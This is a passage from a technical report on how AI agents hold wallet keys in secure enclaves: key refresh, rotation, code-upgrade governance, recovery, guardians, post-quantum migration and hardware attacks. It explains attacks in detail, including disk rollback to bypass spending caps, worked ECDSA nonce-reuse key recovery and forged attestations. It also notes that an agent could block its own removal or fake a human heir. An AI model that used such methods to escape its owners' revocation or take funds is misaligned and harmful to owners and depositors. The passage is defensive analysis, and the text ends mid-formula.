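Yu and colleagues sketch a proof that a wallet built on the split design stays usable if enough key-service nodes survive, the people who approve changes can still reach a quorum, and at least one TEE is uncompromised. Their computer-checked proofs cover only the wallet's internal rules, and they leave recovery and migration for later work. If the approvers are deadlocked, the design lowers the quorum after a timeout. This keeps the wallet usable, but an attacker who can delay the approvers until the timeout then has to win over fewer of them.

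### New shares, new keys and new addresses

The holders of a split key can replace their shares without changing the key. The 2-of-3 example used the line f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17), with the secret 7 at x = 0 and the shares (1, 12), (2, 0) and (3, 5). Now the holders add 4x, which is zero at x = 0:

g(x) = 7 + 9x (mod 17)

The shares become

- g(1) = 16, giving (1, 16)
- g(2) = 25, which leaves 8, giving (2, 8)
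- g(3) = 34, which leaves 0, giving (3, 0).

The secret is still g(0) = 7. Suppose a thief copied (1, 12) last month and steals (2, 8) today. The line through these points has a slope of 8 − 12 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17, so the thief calculates the wrong secret, 12 − 13 = −1, or 16. To get the right one, the thief has to steal two shares between one refresh and the next. The holders must delete their old shares, because any two of those still give 7. They must also delete the number 4, because anyone who knows it can convert an old share into a new one.

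Zhou and colleagues propose such refreshes for the root key because a refresh leaves all the derived keys unchanged. But refreshing is useless once a thief has the whole key.

In that case the owner of a contract account can replace the key, as long as the thief doesn't also have the owner key. The owner of an ordinary account has to move the assets to a new address before the thief takes them. Customers who later pay the old address are paying the thief, and any permissions or reputation attached to that address don't transfer to the new one.

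Replacing a key service's root key changes every key that the service derives from it. Zhou and colleagues describe a handover period during which the old and new root keys both work, so that programs can re-encrypt their data before the service destroys the old one. An agent with a derived wallet key must also use this period to move its money or register the new key with a contract account, because the new key belongs to a different address. An agent that is offline for the whole period could lose its wallet.

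When someone steals a key, the thief can sign anything that the owner can, including a request to replace the key. Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), a protocol for digital identities whose keys can change, handles this with pre-rotation:

1. The owner generates two key pairs, one for now and one for later, and publishes the current public key and a hash of the next one.
2. The owner signs everyday messages with the current key and stores the next private key somewhere else.
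3. To rotate, the owner reveals the next public key, signs the change with its private key and publishes the hash of a third public key.
4. Anyone can check that the revealed key matches the hash from step 1.

With pre-rotation, a thief who has the current key cannot rotate it, because rotation requires the next private key. The next public key is also hidden until the owner reveals it, so before then even a method of computing private keys from public ones would not help the thief. The thief can still spend the money that the current key controls, so pre-rotation protects the agent's identity better than its money. Ordinary Ethereum accounts don't have pre-rotation, though a developer could write it into a contract account.

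The next key also has to be independent of the current one. An agent that keeps both in the same TEE will probably lose both at once. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a similar problem, where an agent derives its next key from its current one and anyone who steals the current key can do the same. It suggests committing to a separate recovery key when the agent is created, which is close to pre-rotation.

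### Whoever approves the code controls the key

The owner of an agent's contract on dstack may be able to get the agent's key without breaking a TEE. The owner can approve a new version of the program that reads the key and sends it out, then start this version on an allowed machine, where the key service gives it the key. At first the owner is the wallet that deployed the contract, which will often be the developer's. Restricting the key to the agent's program therefore offers little assurance unless one knows who can change that program.

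Zhou and Yin describe a stealthy form of this attack. A developer deploys an honest program and wins people's trust, quietly upgrades it to a version that dumps its secrets, then upgrades again to remove the evidence. Their remedy is to require every change in who may receive keys to start on the blockchain, where everyone can see it. This is a real improvement, but the blockchain shows only a hash. Unless the owner publishes the source code, nobody can tell a bug fix from a theft, and the key may be stolen within minutes of the approval.

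The owner can transfer the contract to a wallet that needs several signatures, and add a delay before changes take effect. Phala recommends requiring at least two-thirds of the signers to agree, and accepts that enough colluding signers could still compromise the system. Lit Protocol, which runs a key-management service on dstack, requires two of four signers, less than Phala recommends. A delay helps only people who can act during it, such as depositors who may escape a bad upgrade by withdrawing their money. It doesn't help strangers whose bets are locked in the agent's account.

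Phala also operates a shared contract that lists the approved operating systems and identifies the key service's nodes. Whoever controls that contract could presumably approve a key service that leaks the root key, regardless of the rules in an individual agent's contract. Zhou and colleagues say that several people have to sign changes to the shared contract.

Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management* describes a smart contract that stores keys in encrypted form. It says that only TEEs can decrypt the keys and that neither developers nor node operators can access them. But Oasis also offers "onchain upgrade governance" for agents, so a user still has to find out who can approve an upgrade and whether the new code could export the key.

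If the owner withdraws approval for a version by removing it from the list, the key service will refuse it keys the next time it starts, but a copy that is already running still has its wallet key in memory. Zhou and Yin propose changing the keys regularly and not sending new ones to a suspect machine. This works for stored data, because the machine cannot read anything encrypted with the new keys, but not for a wallet, because the blockchain will go on accepting signatures from the old key.

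An owner could also give up the power to approve code, for example by transferring the contract to an address that nobody controls. Nobody could then use an upgrade of the agent to extract its key, but nobody could fix a bug or install a new signature scheme if the current one fails. If the contract names particular machines, the agent can run only until the last of them breaks. If it allows any machine, the agent can keep moving for as long as there is suitable hardware that the key service accepts. Even then, the agent depends on the people who govern the key service, and its owner cannot remove their powers.

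### Old disks and second copies

The host who runs the agent's machine cannot read its encrypted disk, but can copy the disk and restore the copy later. The old copy still decrypts because the key has not changed. Suppose the agent enforces a $200 daily spending limit using a record on the disk. Once it has spent the $200, a dishonest host could shut it down, restore that morning's disk and restart it with the full $200 available again. With the help of a malicious web page, the host could empty the $50,000 account in 250 rounds.

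Zhou and colleagues suggest a counter that only goes up. The program raises it with every important change, saves it with the encrypted data, and refuses to load data whose counter is lower than the last known value. That value must be stored where the host cannot roll it back, such as on a blockchain. Dstack leaves this check to developers, so an agent may well not have it. A spending limit in a contract account avoids the problem because the blockchain tracks the spending.

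A rollback can restore old code as well as old data. Phala's instructions for undoing an upgrade of the key service rely on the earlier version still being on the approved list. This helps when an upgrade goes wrong, but while a flawed version remains on an approved list, whoever runs the machine may be able to start it and exploit the flaw.

A host could also start a second copy of the agent while the first is still running. Developers sometimes want this so that one copy can take over if the other fails, and dstack is designed to give copies of the same application the same signing key. Suppose both copies read an invoice for $400. If they sign payments with the same transaction number, Ethereum accepts only one. But the copy whose payment failed may look up the next number and try again, so that the supplier gets $800. Yu and colleagues' wallet puts outgoing payments into a single queue,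 which keeps one copy's payments in order but would not coordinate two copies with separate queues. To stop the agent, an operator also has to find and stop every copy.

### How one repeated number reveals a key

Restored state can also expose the private key. Each ECDSA signature uses a secret random number called a nonce, which is unrelated to the transaction counter of the same name. If a program signs two different messages with the same nonce, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key.

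Let the modulus be 101, the private key 37 and the secret nonce 12. The signer computes a public number r from the nonce and publishes it as part of the signature. Let r be 5. (In the earlier Schnorr example, r stood for the secret random number itself.) The other part of the signature on a message m is

s = (m + r × key) / nonce (mod 101).

For the message 20, the bracket is 20 + 5 × 37 = 205, which leaves a remainder of 3 modulo 101. Dividing 3 by 12 modulo 101 gives the signature 76, because 12 × 76 = 912, which also leaves 3. For the message 50, the bracket is 50 + 5 × 37 = 235, which leaves 33. The signature is 28, because 12 × 28 = 336, which also leaves 33.

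An observer sees the messages 20 and 50, the signatures 76 and 28, and the same r in both, which shows that the signer has repeated a nonce. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the key:

nonce = (20 − 50) / (76 − 28) = −30 / 48 = 12 (mod 101).

This is right because 48 × 12 = 576, which leaves 71, and −30 is also 71 modulo 101. The observer then puts the nonce back into the first equation:

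key = (76 × 12 − 20) / 5 = 892 / 5 = 37 (mod 101).

Here 892 leaves 84, and so does 5 × 37 = 185.

A program could expose its key by saving the state of its random number generator to disk. If the host restored the disk, or started a second copy of the program from it, the generator would produce the same "random" numbers again, and the program would use them to sign different payments. The host could then calculate the key from the signatures on the public ledger without breaking into the TEE.

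The usual remedy is to make the nonce deterministic. The signer computes it from the private key and the message with a keyed hash instead of using a random number generator. Different messages then get different nonces. Signing the same message twice produces the same signature, which gives an observer no new information.

This remedy is unsafe for simple threshold signing. In the Schnorr example, the number e, which depends on the message and on all the holders' random numbers, was 2. The first holder had a piece of the key equal to 1 and a random number of 4, so it published 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. Suppose another holder asks to sign the same message again but changes its own random number, so that e becomes 3. If the first holder reuses 4, it publishes 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, and the difference between 7 and 6 reveals its piece of the key. Holders in such a scheme need fresh random numbers for every attempt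 and must never go back to an old state.

### An agent whose network comes from its key

For most agents the key and the model are independent, so an operator can replace the model without anyone outside noticing. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes an agent built to prevent this. Its neural network has only 416 weights, and its software calculates all of them from the private key. When the agent is registered, the software publishes a fingerprint of the weights and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the weights and the public key come from the same secret without revealing that secret. Every later step needs a signature from the key and a new proof that the step used those weights. A program on the Solana blockchain checks both.

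This makes restarts fairly simple. The host can recalculate the weights from the key. The blockchain stores a fingerprint of the agent's latest internal state, so the Solana program rejects any step that starts from an older one. In a test lasting 2.36 days, the agent completed 166 steps and resumed correctly after two restarts. When the experimenter submitted two updates from the same starting state, only the first succeeded. An update with substituted weights also failed.

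The experimenter scripted these attacks on a Solana test network, where tokens are worth nothing. Each step's proof took about 39 seconds on a graphics card, even for such a small neural network. The weights are effectively random and untrained, and ordinary training would break their link to the key. The experiment shows that a neural network can be bound to a key, but it is far from producing a useful agent with that property.

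On 2 August 2026 the upgrade authority over the agent's Solana programs was irreversibly removed, so nobody can now change the rules they enforce or fix their flaws. The paper reports that in one of the programs, an outsider with a copy of an agent's registration proof could register the agent first, blocking the real registration, and choose which key must sign the agent's input data. The outsider could not steal the agent or its money. Requiring the agent's own signature would fix this flaw, but would now require a new program.

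Despite the freeze, the agent still depends on its host. The private key sits unencrypted on one machine, and the operator can halt the agent by ceasing to produce proofs. Anyone who copies the key can recalculate the weights and act as the agent with its full authority. The design offers no way to move the agent to a new key after a theft, so the owner can only abandon it and register another, with different weights and no recorded link to the first agent's history.

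## Recovering or revoking control of a key

Owners sometimes lose keys or want to take one away from an agent that misbehaves. They can prepare for both, but a thief can also exploit any recovery method. A blockchain gives control to anyone who produces the evidence that the account's rules require, because it holds no record of who the rightful owner is.

### The old key back, or a new key in charge

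Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, compare 77 published recovery designs, most of them for cryptocurrency wallets, and sort them by what the owner has after recovery. The 38 secret-restoring designs return the old key to the owner, for instance by combining shares of it. The 16 control-restoring designs abandon the old key and make the account accept a new one. Another 16 do some of both, and the other seven are mostly tools for extracting keys from devices and backups.

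The difference matters most after a theft, because the thief also has the old key that the owner restores. A new key shuts the thief out, but ordinary Ethereum accounts cannot accept one. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that many designs explain how to recover a key but not what to do next, such as whether to replace it. In 46 of the 77 designs, the owner ends up with the same secret or an equivalent one.

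Control of a key also includes the ability to revoke an agent's power to sign. Getting another copy of the agent's key does not stop the agent from using its own.

### Backups

The simplest backup is a seed phrase on paper, but anyone who finds the paper can spend the money. Ledger offers a more elaborate backup, Ledger Recover, in which the owner's device splits the secret behind the seed phrase into encrypted fragments that outside providers store. After losing the device, an owner must pass an identity check before the providers release the fragments to a Ledger device, which reassembles them. This backup would survive a house fire, but an impostor who passes the identity check may get the money, and so may providers who collude.

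A sealed key with this kind of backup is no longer sealed, because anyone who can restore the backup can sign. The key service in dstack avoids this problem by recomputing the key only for approved code, but this shifts the risk to whoever approves the code.

Only three of the 77 papers include a user study, so there is little evidence about how well people can recover or revoke control of a key. In one study, 18 participants each gave physical shares to five confidants and later collected enough to meet a 3-of-5 threshold. The method was practical, but the participants were students with nothing at stake. Coordinating a recovery could also take days or weeks, and an agent can make many payments in that time.

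### Guardians and waiting periods

A contract account can name guardians: people, companies or devices that can jointly replace the owner key. In the Argent Vault wallet, a majority of the guardians must approve the new key, and the contract then waits 48 hours. Safe, another wallet maker, lets a designated recoverer propose a new owner, and the current signers can cancel the proposal during a delay.

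Guardians can conspire to install a key of their own, and an attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive them. The delay gives an honest owner time to notice and cancel, but someone who has stolen the current owner key can also cancel every attempt at recovery, or just empty the account while the guardians wait. Guardians with a delay therefore protect much better against losing a key than against having it stolen.

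When an agent holds a key, the owner must also decide whose signature can cancel the agent's removal. If the agent's own signature can, the agent can block its removal, and so can anyone who deceives it. The agent's key should therefore only have permission to spend.

Even then, the agent keeps spending during the wait. With a 48-hour delay, the owner could lose up to $600 under the earlier $200 daily cap, or everything if there is no cap. A better design would let any single guardian freeze the agent's spending at once, and require the majority and the delay only for installing a new owner. A malicious guardian could then interrupt the agent but not take its money.

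Becerra Sanchez and colleagues note that a recovery proposal on a public blockchain can also reveal that an owner is in trouble and who the guardians are. A thief could use this information to choose a victim and people to impersonate.

### Time locks and timed release

A time lock is a rule that holds a requested transfer for a set period before carrying it out. The agent's contract might pay anything under $200 immediately and hold larger transfers for a day, during which the owner can cancel them. The delay does not protect an owner who is not watching for transfers. Anyone who can cancel transfers can also block every large one and demand payment to stop, although they cannot take the money themselves.

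An owner can also sign an emergency transfer in advance and store it. Anyone who finds it can submit it, but the money can go only to the address the owner chose, so a thief gains nothing without that address's key. The fee in the signed transfer may be too low years later, however. On an ordinary Ethereum account, the transfer must also carry the next value of the account's counter, so the agent's next payment makes it invalid. This method therefore suits savings that rarely move much better than an agent that pays every day.

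Timed release hands over control on a date fixed in advance. The developers of tee_hee_he, for example, arranged for it to give up its credentials after seven days. Nobody can intervene before then, and whoever runs the machine can prevent the release by switching it off. A program in a TEE may also depend on its host for the time, so a dishonest host could trigger the release early. A smart contract can measure time by counting blocks instead.

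### Inactivity switches

An inactivity switch, or dead man's switch, passes control to a named successor if the owner fails to check in for a set period, for example 90 days. It needs no guardians or proof, which makes it attractive for inheritance. But the successor has a reason to want the owner to miss the deadline, and might take the owner's device or keep quiet during the owner's long stay in hospital. A thief who has the owner's key can also keep checking in forever, which keeps the successor out.

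If any payment from the account counts as a sign of life, an agent that pays for its own server every day will keep resetting the dead man's switch long after its owner has died. The check-in therefore has to require a key that the agent cannot use. Even this may fail if the owner tires of checking in and asks the agent to do it.

### What extra shares are worth

Suppose that over some period the owner loses any given share of a key with probability 5%, a thief steals it with probability 2%, and all these events are independent. In a 2-of-3 split, the owner loses access if at least two shares go missing, and the thief gets control by stealing at least two:

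loss = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

theft = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184

The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Arrangement | Chance that the owner loses access | Chance that a thief gets control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One key | 5% | 2% |
| Three full copies of one key | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

Keeping full copies of the key nearly eliminates the risk of loss but almost triples the risk of theft. A 3-of-3 split does the reverse, and a 2-of-3 split reduces both risks compared with a single key. With $50,000 in the account, the expected loss is about $3,500 with one key, $420 with 2-of-3 and $7,100 with 3-of-3.

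Suppose the owner of the 2-of-3 account wants to reduce the remaining 0.73% chance of losing access, and adds an emergency key that works alone, with the same 5% risk of loss and 2% risk of theft. The chance of losing access falls to 0.04%, because the emergency key would have to go missing too. But the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to 2.1%, slightly worse than with a single key. A thief will use whichever path is easiest, so a careful threshold scheme adds little protection if the account can also be recovered through an email address with a weak password.

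The figures also depend heavily on the thefts being independent. If all three shares are on the same model of chip, a single flaw in it could expose them all at once. If each share still has a 2% chance of theft, but half of that comes from such a flaw, the chance of theft with 2-of-3 is about 1.03%, nearly nine times the figure in the table. With 3-of-3 it is about 1%, more than a thousand times higher than before. Adding more shares on the same hardware would barely help, because the 1% chance of a common flaw would remain. The owner would do better to put the shares on chips from different manufacturers, running different software and held by people with different employers.

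### When nobody arranged a path

Outsiders may have some power over the assets in an account even if it has no recovery path. Circle and Tether can freeze the tokens they issue, including those held by an agent with a sealed key, because the token contract blocks transfers of a frozen balance even when the agent's signature is valid. Freezing revokes the agent's control of the tokens but doesn't return them to the owner. Tether's contract also lets the company destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones elsewhere, which can amount to recovery for someone who persuades Tether to do it.

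An agent can escape a freeze by exchanging its tokens for ether before the issuer acts. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) groups freezes with other measures at the edges of the system, such as websites delisting an agent and data services refusing to deal with it, and compares them all to quarantine. Issuers can also freeze tokens wrongly, either by mistake or under pressure from governments or people making false claims.

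A blockchain's participants can also step in by changing its software, as Ethereum's did after an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO in June 2016. The DAO's rules happened to prevent the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about a month, which gave participants time to adopt new software. In July, that software moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused to adopt the software, and their version survives as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

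A year later, in November 2017, a user destroyed a shared contract, apparently by accident. The contract held code that several hundred wallets made by the company Parity needed to work, and about 514,000 ether has been stuck in those wallets ever since. The owners still have their keys, but the code that would check their signatures and release the money is gone. Developers proposed a fix, but the network never adopted it. The amount was about a seventh of what the attacker took from The DAO, and there was no thief to stop and no deadline to meet. By then, many users also thought that a second rescue would make exceptions routine. An agent with a contract account should not depend on shared code that somebody else can destroy.

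Nobody can directly count how much money people have lost by losing their keys, because a coin whose owner lost the key looks exactly like one whose owner is saving it on the ledger. Estimates of lost bitcoin therefore infer loss from inactivity, and they depend on how long a coin must go unmoved before it is counted as lost. The largest single uncertainty is the 1.1 million bitcoin belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, which have not moved since 2011, according to Exame's *Desenvolvedores propõem congelar bitcoins de Satoshi por risco de ataques quânticos* (2026). Those coins are more than 5% of all bitcoin, and they could be permanently lost or still spendable.

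### An owner who dies

Control can also become irrecoverable when nothing has gone wrong with the agent itself. Suppose one person holds the only key that can revoke an agent, and dies without telling anyone where the key is. The agent keeps trading, and the heirs can't revoke it without the key, even if they have a death certificate and a court order. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral". They add that an agent that runs out of money may only be dormant, since anyone can send it funds, even decades later.

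Their paper is a work of speculative design, which explores a possible future by inventing objects from it. It invents an Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a human heir. When witnesses certify the owner's death, the heir has a period in which to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons.

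Hu and Fangting then attack their own design. Someone could bribe witnesses to certify the death of a living owner, and the standard would carry out the theft. Someone who holds a dead owner's keys could suppress evidence of the death and keep collecting the agent's profits. Worst, a contract that transfers valuable property when a particular person dies gives the heir a motive for murder. The designers respond with more witnesses, financial deposits and a period for objections. In the last round, the agent hires people to pass the identity checks for a nonexistent human and names that human as its heir. Hu and Fangting used language models to play both sides, and the exercise doesn't show how often such attacks would happen. The attacks on the death certificate are still plausible, because they require only bribery or violence, not an advance in AI.

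*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which an agent starts work only after its owner's death. Anyone can file a claim that the owner has died by putting up a deposit, and stronger evidence shortens the period for objections. An authenticated sign of life from the owner cancels the process. If the owner authenticates with a key, someone who steals it could cancel claims even after the owner has died, preventing the agent from starting. Once the agent starts, nobody can change its instructions, and it stops only in ways that its owner agreed to beforehand. People can draft and simulate such wills on the project's website, but not activate them.

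Only four of the 77 recovery designs that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues examined deal with an owner's death or incapacity. They argue that estates need separate treatment because heirs may dispute each other's claims and owners may change their minds.

A simpler but partial solution is to give the agent's key an expiry date. The agent's permission then lapses unless a living owner renews it, so nobody has to prove a death. Because expiry transfers control to no one, the most an attacker can do with it is prevent a renewal and so stop the agent. The heirs still need a guardian or an inactivity switch to get the money.

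### When the signature scheme has to change

Every account described so far depends on a signature scheme that may have to be replaced, and it is unclear how soon. OpenAI and Anthropic published a statement on December 5, 2026 that does not mention signatures or blockchains. In it, the companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Two of the standards are signature schemes, so replacements for today's signatures are available and, as far as the companies know, sound. The companies say they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

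Blockchain developers disagree about the danger. In a message that The Block reproduced, Justin Drake urged large custodians to move their assets within 8 to 12 weeks but told anyone with less than $10 million to do nothing yet. Julian Ma of Ethlabs, a nonprofit that develops Ethereum, sees no reason to believe anything is broken now, according to The Block's *'Big comms failure'* (2026). Ethlabs nevertheless withdrew another upgrade, which Ma had worked on for a year, to free people for this work.

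Ethereum's developers plan a new transaction type, EIP-8141, that would let accounts choose their own signature schemes. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'* (2026) reports that the Foundation's internal deadline for the wider transition is 2029, while Drake has proposed December 2028 and Ethlabs 2027. Accounts with lost keys will be unable to switch schemes, and some with sealed keys may be unable to as well.

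Accounts that cannot switch vary in how exposed they are. An Ethereum address hides the public key until the account first signs a transaction, so a lost key that has never signed anything still has some protection. An agent that makes payments every day no longer has this protection, because its first payment revealed its public key.

For the exposed accounts, a blockchain can either leave the old signatures valid, so that whoever breaks them first takes the money, or disable them, which locks out any owner who has not moved their funds. Bitcoin's developers have the most detailed plan for disabling them. In *BIP 361*, Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026) propose that the network stop accepting payments to old addresses about three years after activation, and that two years later an old signature no longer be enough to spend. They calculate that over 34% of all bitcoin had exposed public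 keys in March 2026. A more recent census, in *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures a priority*, puts the share at 35.6%, or about 7.16 million bitcoin. Many of the owners can still move their coins, so neither figure is an estimate of lost coins.

The proposal would let real owners spend their coins through what it calls a rescue protocol. Most wallets since 2012 have computed their keys from a seed using a one-way function. An attacker who works out a private key from its public key still doesn't know the secret from which the wallet derived it. The owner knows that secret and could prove this without revealing it. Lopp and colleagues know of no such advantage for owners of Bitcoin's oldest type of output, which contains the bare public key. They support a separate proposal for how people may spend those coins.

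Many agents would probably fail the same test. If a program generates a random private key inside a TEE, the key isn't derived from a seed, so an attacker who computes it has the same secret information as the agent. A key that dstack derives from a root key is more likely to pass, because only the key service has the root key. But the network would have to accept proofs about that particular derivation, which a rule written for ordinary wallets would not cover.

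Tadge Dryja, a Bitcoin researcher, describes a dilemma in choosing what counts as proof of ownership. Requiring a secret that confers control by itself, such as a seed, destroys the coins of owners who don't have one. But if weaker secrets are also accepted, such as the extended public key from which a wallet computes its addresses, thieves who have obtained them can take some of the coins.

An earlier version of the plan would have frozen old coins outright. Lopp said in April that he disliked the idea but disliked the alternative more. Critics replied that Bitcoin could recover from a large theft but not from the precedent of a freeze, which governments might ask developers to repeat. They also said that prisoners and people who never heard of the deadline would lose their savings. That last objection still applies to the gentler version, since some owners will miss any deadline. CryptoPotato's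 *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target* reports that the proposal remains a draft with no activation date. Nine prominent developers aim to draft new signature proposals by the end of January 2027, and say they know of no concrete attack.

A sealed agent may need to replace its signature scheme more than once. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No production system was using HAWK, but a sealed agent whose developers had allowed it only one change of scheme, to HAWK, would have been left with a second weak scheme and no way to replace it.

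The recovery paths have to change along with the main key. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues warn that old guardian keys, fallback keys and pre-signed transfers can remain as ways around a new signature scheme. If an owner moves an agent's account to post-quantum signatures but leaves three guardians on the old scheme, an attacker who can break the old signatures needs only two of the guardians' keys to install a new owner.

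## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that guards keys

An agent has exclusive custody of its key only if nobody can read the memory of its TEE or forge its attestation. In 2025, researchers did both with equipment that cost less than $1,000. In 2026, two other researchers found a way to forge attestations on an older AMD server chip without opening the machine.

### Encryption that repeats itself

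A program in a TEE keeps most of its data in ordinary memory chips, so the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. Intel's original SGX, made for PCs, varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this variation on its servers to protect up to 1 TB. On those servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and AMD's servers share this weakness. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeated at that address can tell that the data is the same without decrypting it. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for the machines they run, calls this repetition a major root cause of the recent attacks.

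Researchers had broken SGX before. In 2020, *SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, built on CacheOut, an attack that retrieved the contents of a protected program's memory. CacheOut used only software, and makers can usually fix the flaws behind such attacks with an update. In the same year, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the wires between the processor and its memory, as described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They could see which addresses a program used, but not the data. Chuang and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for such a setup, which made the attack seem practical mainly for governments and large laboratories.

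### Three attacks on the memory wires

The attacks of 2025 all use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the first, Battering RAM. Their interposer costs less than 50 euros and works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so software that is allowed to use one address can reach the protected data behind the other. Intel acknowledges that this lets an attacker freely read and change memory that SGX protects. The chip makers had already responded to a similar attack from 2024, but Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM evades startup checks for duplicate addresses because it creates the duplicates later.

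WireTap, a purely passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, also with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

Four weeks later, much the same team published TEE.fail, which extends the attack to DDR5, the newer memory. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC chips, again for less than $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips as affected too. The attacker also has to modify the operating system, which the machine's owner can do.

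The earlier example of an ECDSA signature shows how an observer can learn a key without decrypting anything. The secret nonce was 12, which is 1100 in binary. Signing software typically processes the nonce a few bits at a time. It might split 1100 into 11 and 00, and use each pair to look up one of four table entries, numbered 0 to 3. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table, and watches which ciphertexts appear during signing. Entry 3 followed by entry 0 means 1100, so the nonce is 12. The attacker calculates the private key from the nonce as before, but needs only one signature instead of two.

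Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation. On the AMD machine, they extracted ECDSA signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's newest chips can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device on the wires. They targeted the widely used OpenSSL library, not a crypto wallet, but an agent that pays from an ordinary Ethereum account also signs with ECDSA, so its wallet key is probably vulnerable to the same method.

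### A false machine that passes as genuine

An attacker must be physically present to read a machine's memory, and doing so exposes the keys on that machine. An attestation key is much more useful to an attacker, who can use it to sign a false report about a program running anywhere.

Intel certifies a key in each chip, and that key certifies the attestation keys that sign reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the chip's key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them create their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one forged report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its code fingerprint was nonsensical. This review is by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

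Suppose the agent with $50,000 gets its wallet key from a key service, and its contract allows any genuine machine to run it. A thief buys a server, extracts its attestation key at home, and uses it to send the service a false report that the server is running the agent's approved code. The service then sends the thief the wallet key. The thief doesn't need to go near the agent's machine or know where it is. If the contract lists particular machines, the thief needs an attestation key from one of them.

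A false machine might also join the key service and, in dstack's simpler design, receive a full copy of the root key. The WireTap researchers did something similar to Secret Network, a blockchain for private smart contracts, by joining its test network with a forged attestation and receiving the secret from which the network derives its keys. In the later attack, Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key from memory and used it to reach Secret's master key without forging anything.

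Splitting the root key among nodes helps against the theft of one node's share, but less against forgery. One extracted key can sign reports for any number of false nodes, so a thief might collect enough shares without breaking into a second chip. To prevent this, the service would have to check that its nodes run on different chips held by different parties.

Forgery also undermines the claim that a key was generated inside a TEE. An operator could generate a wallet key on a laptop, keep a copy, and sign a false attestation that a sealed program had created it. Depositors would find a valid attestation for published code, but the operator could take their money at any time without another hardware attack.

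Chuang and colleagues broke the TEE guarantees for applications built on dstack, including a front end for a language model. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own. A host could use this to run an agent's model unprotected, or swap in another model, while showing customers proof of a protected one. Automata, a company whose smart contracts check attestations for many projects, accepted a forged report on a test network. TEE.fail lists ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, among the projects that lose their guarantees as a result.

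### What the makers promised

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its server encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and did not change its position after TEE.fail. An integrity setting on its newer chips can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which create duplicate addresses. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the encryption on existing chips with an update, so a vulnerable server stays vulnerable until someone replaces it.

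The makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company. An attacker would have to get past guards and work on a live machine, and the cloud company would lose far more by driving away customers than it could gain by stealing. But KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government might have the necessary access.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The makers' documents contradict this, but it describes fairly well what many blockchain projects were relying on. Some networks accept a server from anyone, anywhere, as long as it produces a valid attestation. An agent's host on such a network may be anonymous, and neither company promised to keep a key safe from the machine's host.

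The fall in equipment prices matters most for these hosts. If a host has a 50% chance of extracting the key to a $50,000 wallet, the attempt is worth $25,000 on average. That would not have covered equipment costing $170,000, but it easily covers equipment costing $1,000. With $1,000 equipment and the same odds, attacking any wallet that holds more than $2,000 is profitable on average, ignoring the host's time and the risk of prison. Smaller wallets are also at risk if contracts accept any machine, because one attestation key could open 200 wallets of $500 each.

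### An attack from inside the promise

Shen and Qin's attack is harder for a maker to dismiss because it needs no physical access. The attacker controls the host's software and can rewrite its firmware, and AMD's threat model covers both capabilities. Shen and Qin tested the attack on an EPYC 7413, from the Milan generation, the first to offer the current version of AMD's TEE.

AMD designed these chips so that breaking old firmware would not help anyone impersonate new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and firmware versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the signing secret for version v is

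secret(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times.

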